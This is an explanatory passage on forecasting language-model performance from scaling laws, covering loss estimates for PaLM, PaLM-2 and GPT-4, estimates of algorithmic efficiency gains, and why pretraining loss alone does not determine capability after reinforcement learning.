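Forecasters outside the large developers have a harder problem, because they often don't know a model's loss or how it was trained. In 2022 and 2023, one forecaster on an online forum used scaling laws to compare PaLM and PaLM-2 from Google, and GPT-4 from OpenAI, with the earlier GPT-3 models. The forecaster plotted benchmark scores against estimated loss, fitted S-shaped curves, and checked whether each new model followed the trend.

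The first graphs used Kaplan's law to estimate the loss. In 2023 the forecaster switched to the reducible loss under Chinchilla's published law. For PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, the calculation is

406.4/(5.4×10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(7.8×10^11)^0.28 ≈ 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23 nats

Besiroglu's later refit gives 0.13 nats for PaLM, so the model's position on the axis depended heavily on which law was used. Switching from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's also made forecast progress faster, even with no new models added, because Chinchilla's law implies that a given improvement takes less compute.

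The other models required more guesswork:

| Model | Basis for its position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | Leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens | On trend for a compute budget between 3.9×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOPs |
| GPT-4 | An outside estimate of 2×10^25 FLOPs, assuming the best split | On trend on average across four benchmarks |

GPT-4's results varied across the tests that made up its average. It did better than expected on a set of school science questions, worse than expected on two tests of reading and reasoning, and as expected on a fourth test.

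The method treats models from different developers as one family. It assumes that a given N and D lead to the same loss whoever trains the model, and that equal loss means equal benchmark scores. The forecaster explicitly assumed part of this, that the teams behind the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws were about equally good at training models. GPT-4's average result is compatible with these assumptions but only weakly supports them. The forecaster had expected better training methods to put GPT-4 above the trend, so its average result could also reflect better training methods offset by an overestimate of its compute.

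### Why one family's law does not forecast the next

The next generation of models usually has a better training recipe, and so follows a different law. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such improvements as shifting the whole curve, so that models need less training compute to reach the same ability.

Estimates of how fast the curve shifts vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for matching abilities that earlier models had reached. Both estimates are based on measures of ability, not loss.

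Even the lowest figure, a sixfold gain per year, would quickly make a law out of date if it applied fully to loss. After two years, a new recipe would use compute 36 times as efficiently. Under Besiroglu's refit, its reducible loss at a given budget would be 36^(−0.178) ≈ 0.53 times the old forecast. At Chinchilla's budget, the total loss would be 1.90 nats instead of 1.97. The old law's forecast would be nearly 4 per cent too high for the new recipe, even if the law predicted larger models of its own family perfectly.

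Multiplying the compute by an estimated efficiency gain is only a partial remedy, because the gain may depend on scale, as Gundlach's group found for the move from LSTMs to transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical improvement equivalent to 2 times the compute at 10^15 FLOPs and 1,000 times at 10^25, so a test on small models would badly underestimate the gain at large scale.

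Recent disclosures suggest that changes in training recipe matter a great deal in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan was first author of the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and Kaplan says public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. A forecaster who used those estimates with an old curve would have overstated the compute but missed the improvements in recipe, and these errors would have at least partly offset each other.

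In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have missed most of the later fall. The losses alone do not show how much of the acceleration came from better recipes rather than more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that part of the acceleration is a measurement artefact, since the held-out set is small.

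### Why the loss does not determine ability

Even a correct forecast of a model's loss leaves its abilities uncertain. The laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, to teach skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect this second stage. The table gives some of Anthropic's figures, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A higher capability index means a more capable model.

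| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower index than o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly the same loss, but their index rises from 130 to 140.

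Ability is hard to predict even without reinforcement learning. Gadre and colleagues fitted a second curve that converts loss into the average error rate on 17 tests. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on one of their three text collections, the predicted average was within 0.05 per cent of the true average. When they left the largest model out of this second fit, the prediction was off by 10.6 per cent. Single tests were much less predictable. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26 to 82 per cent, depending on the training text.
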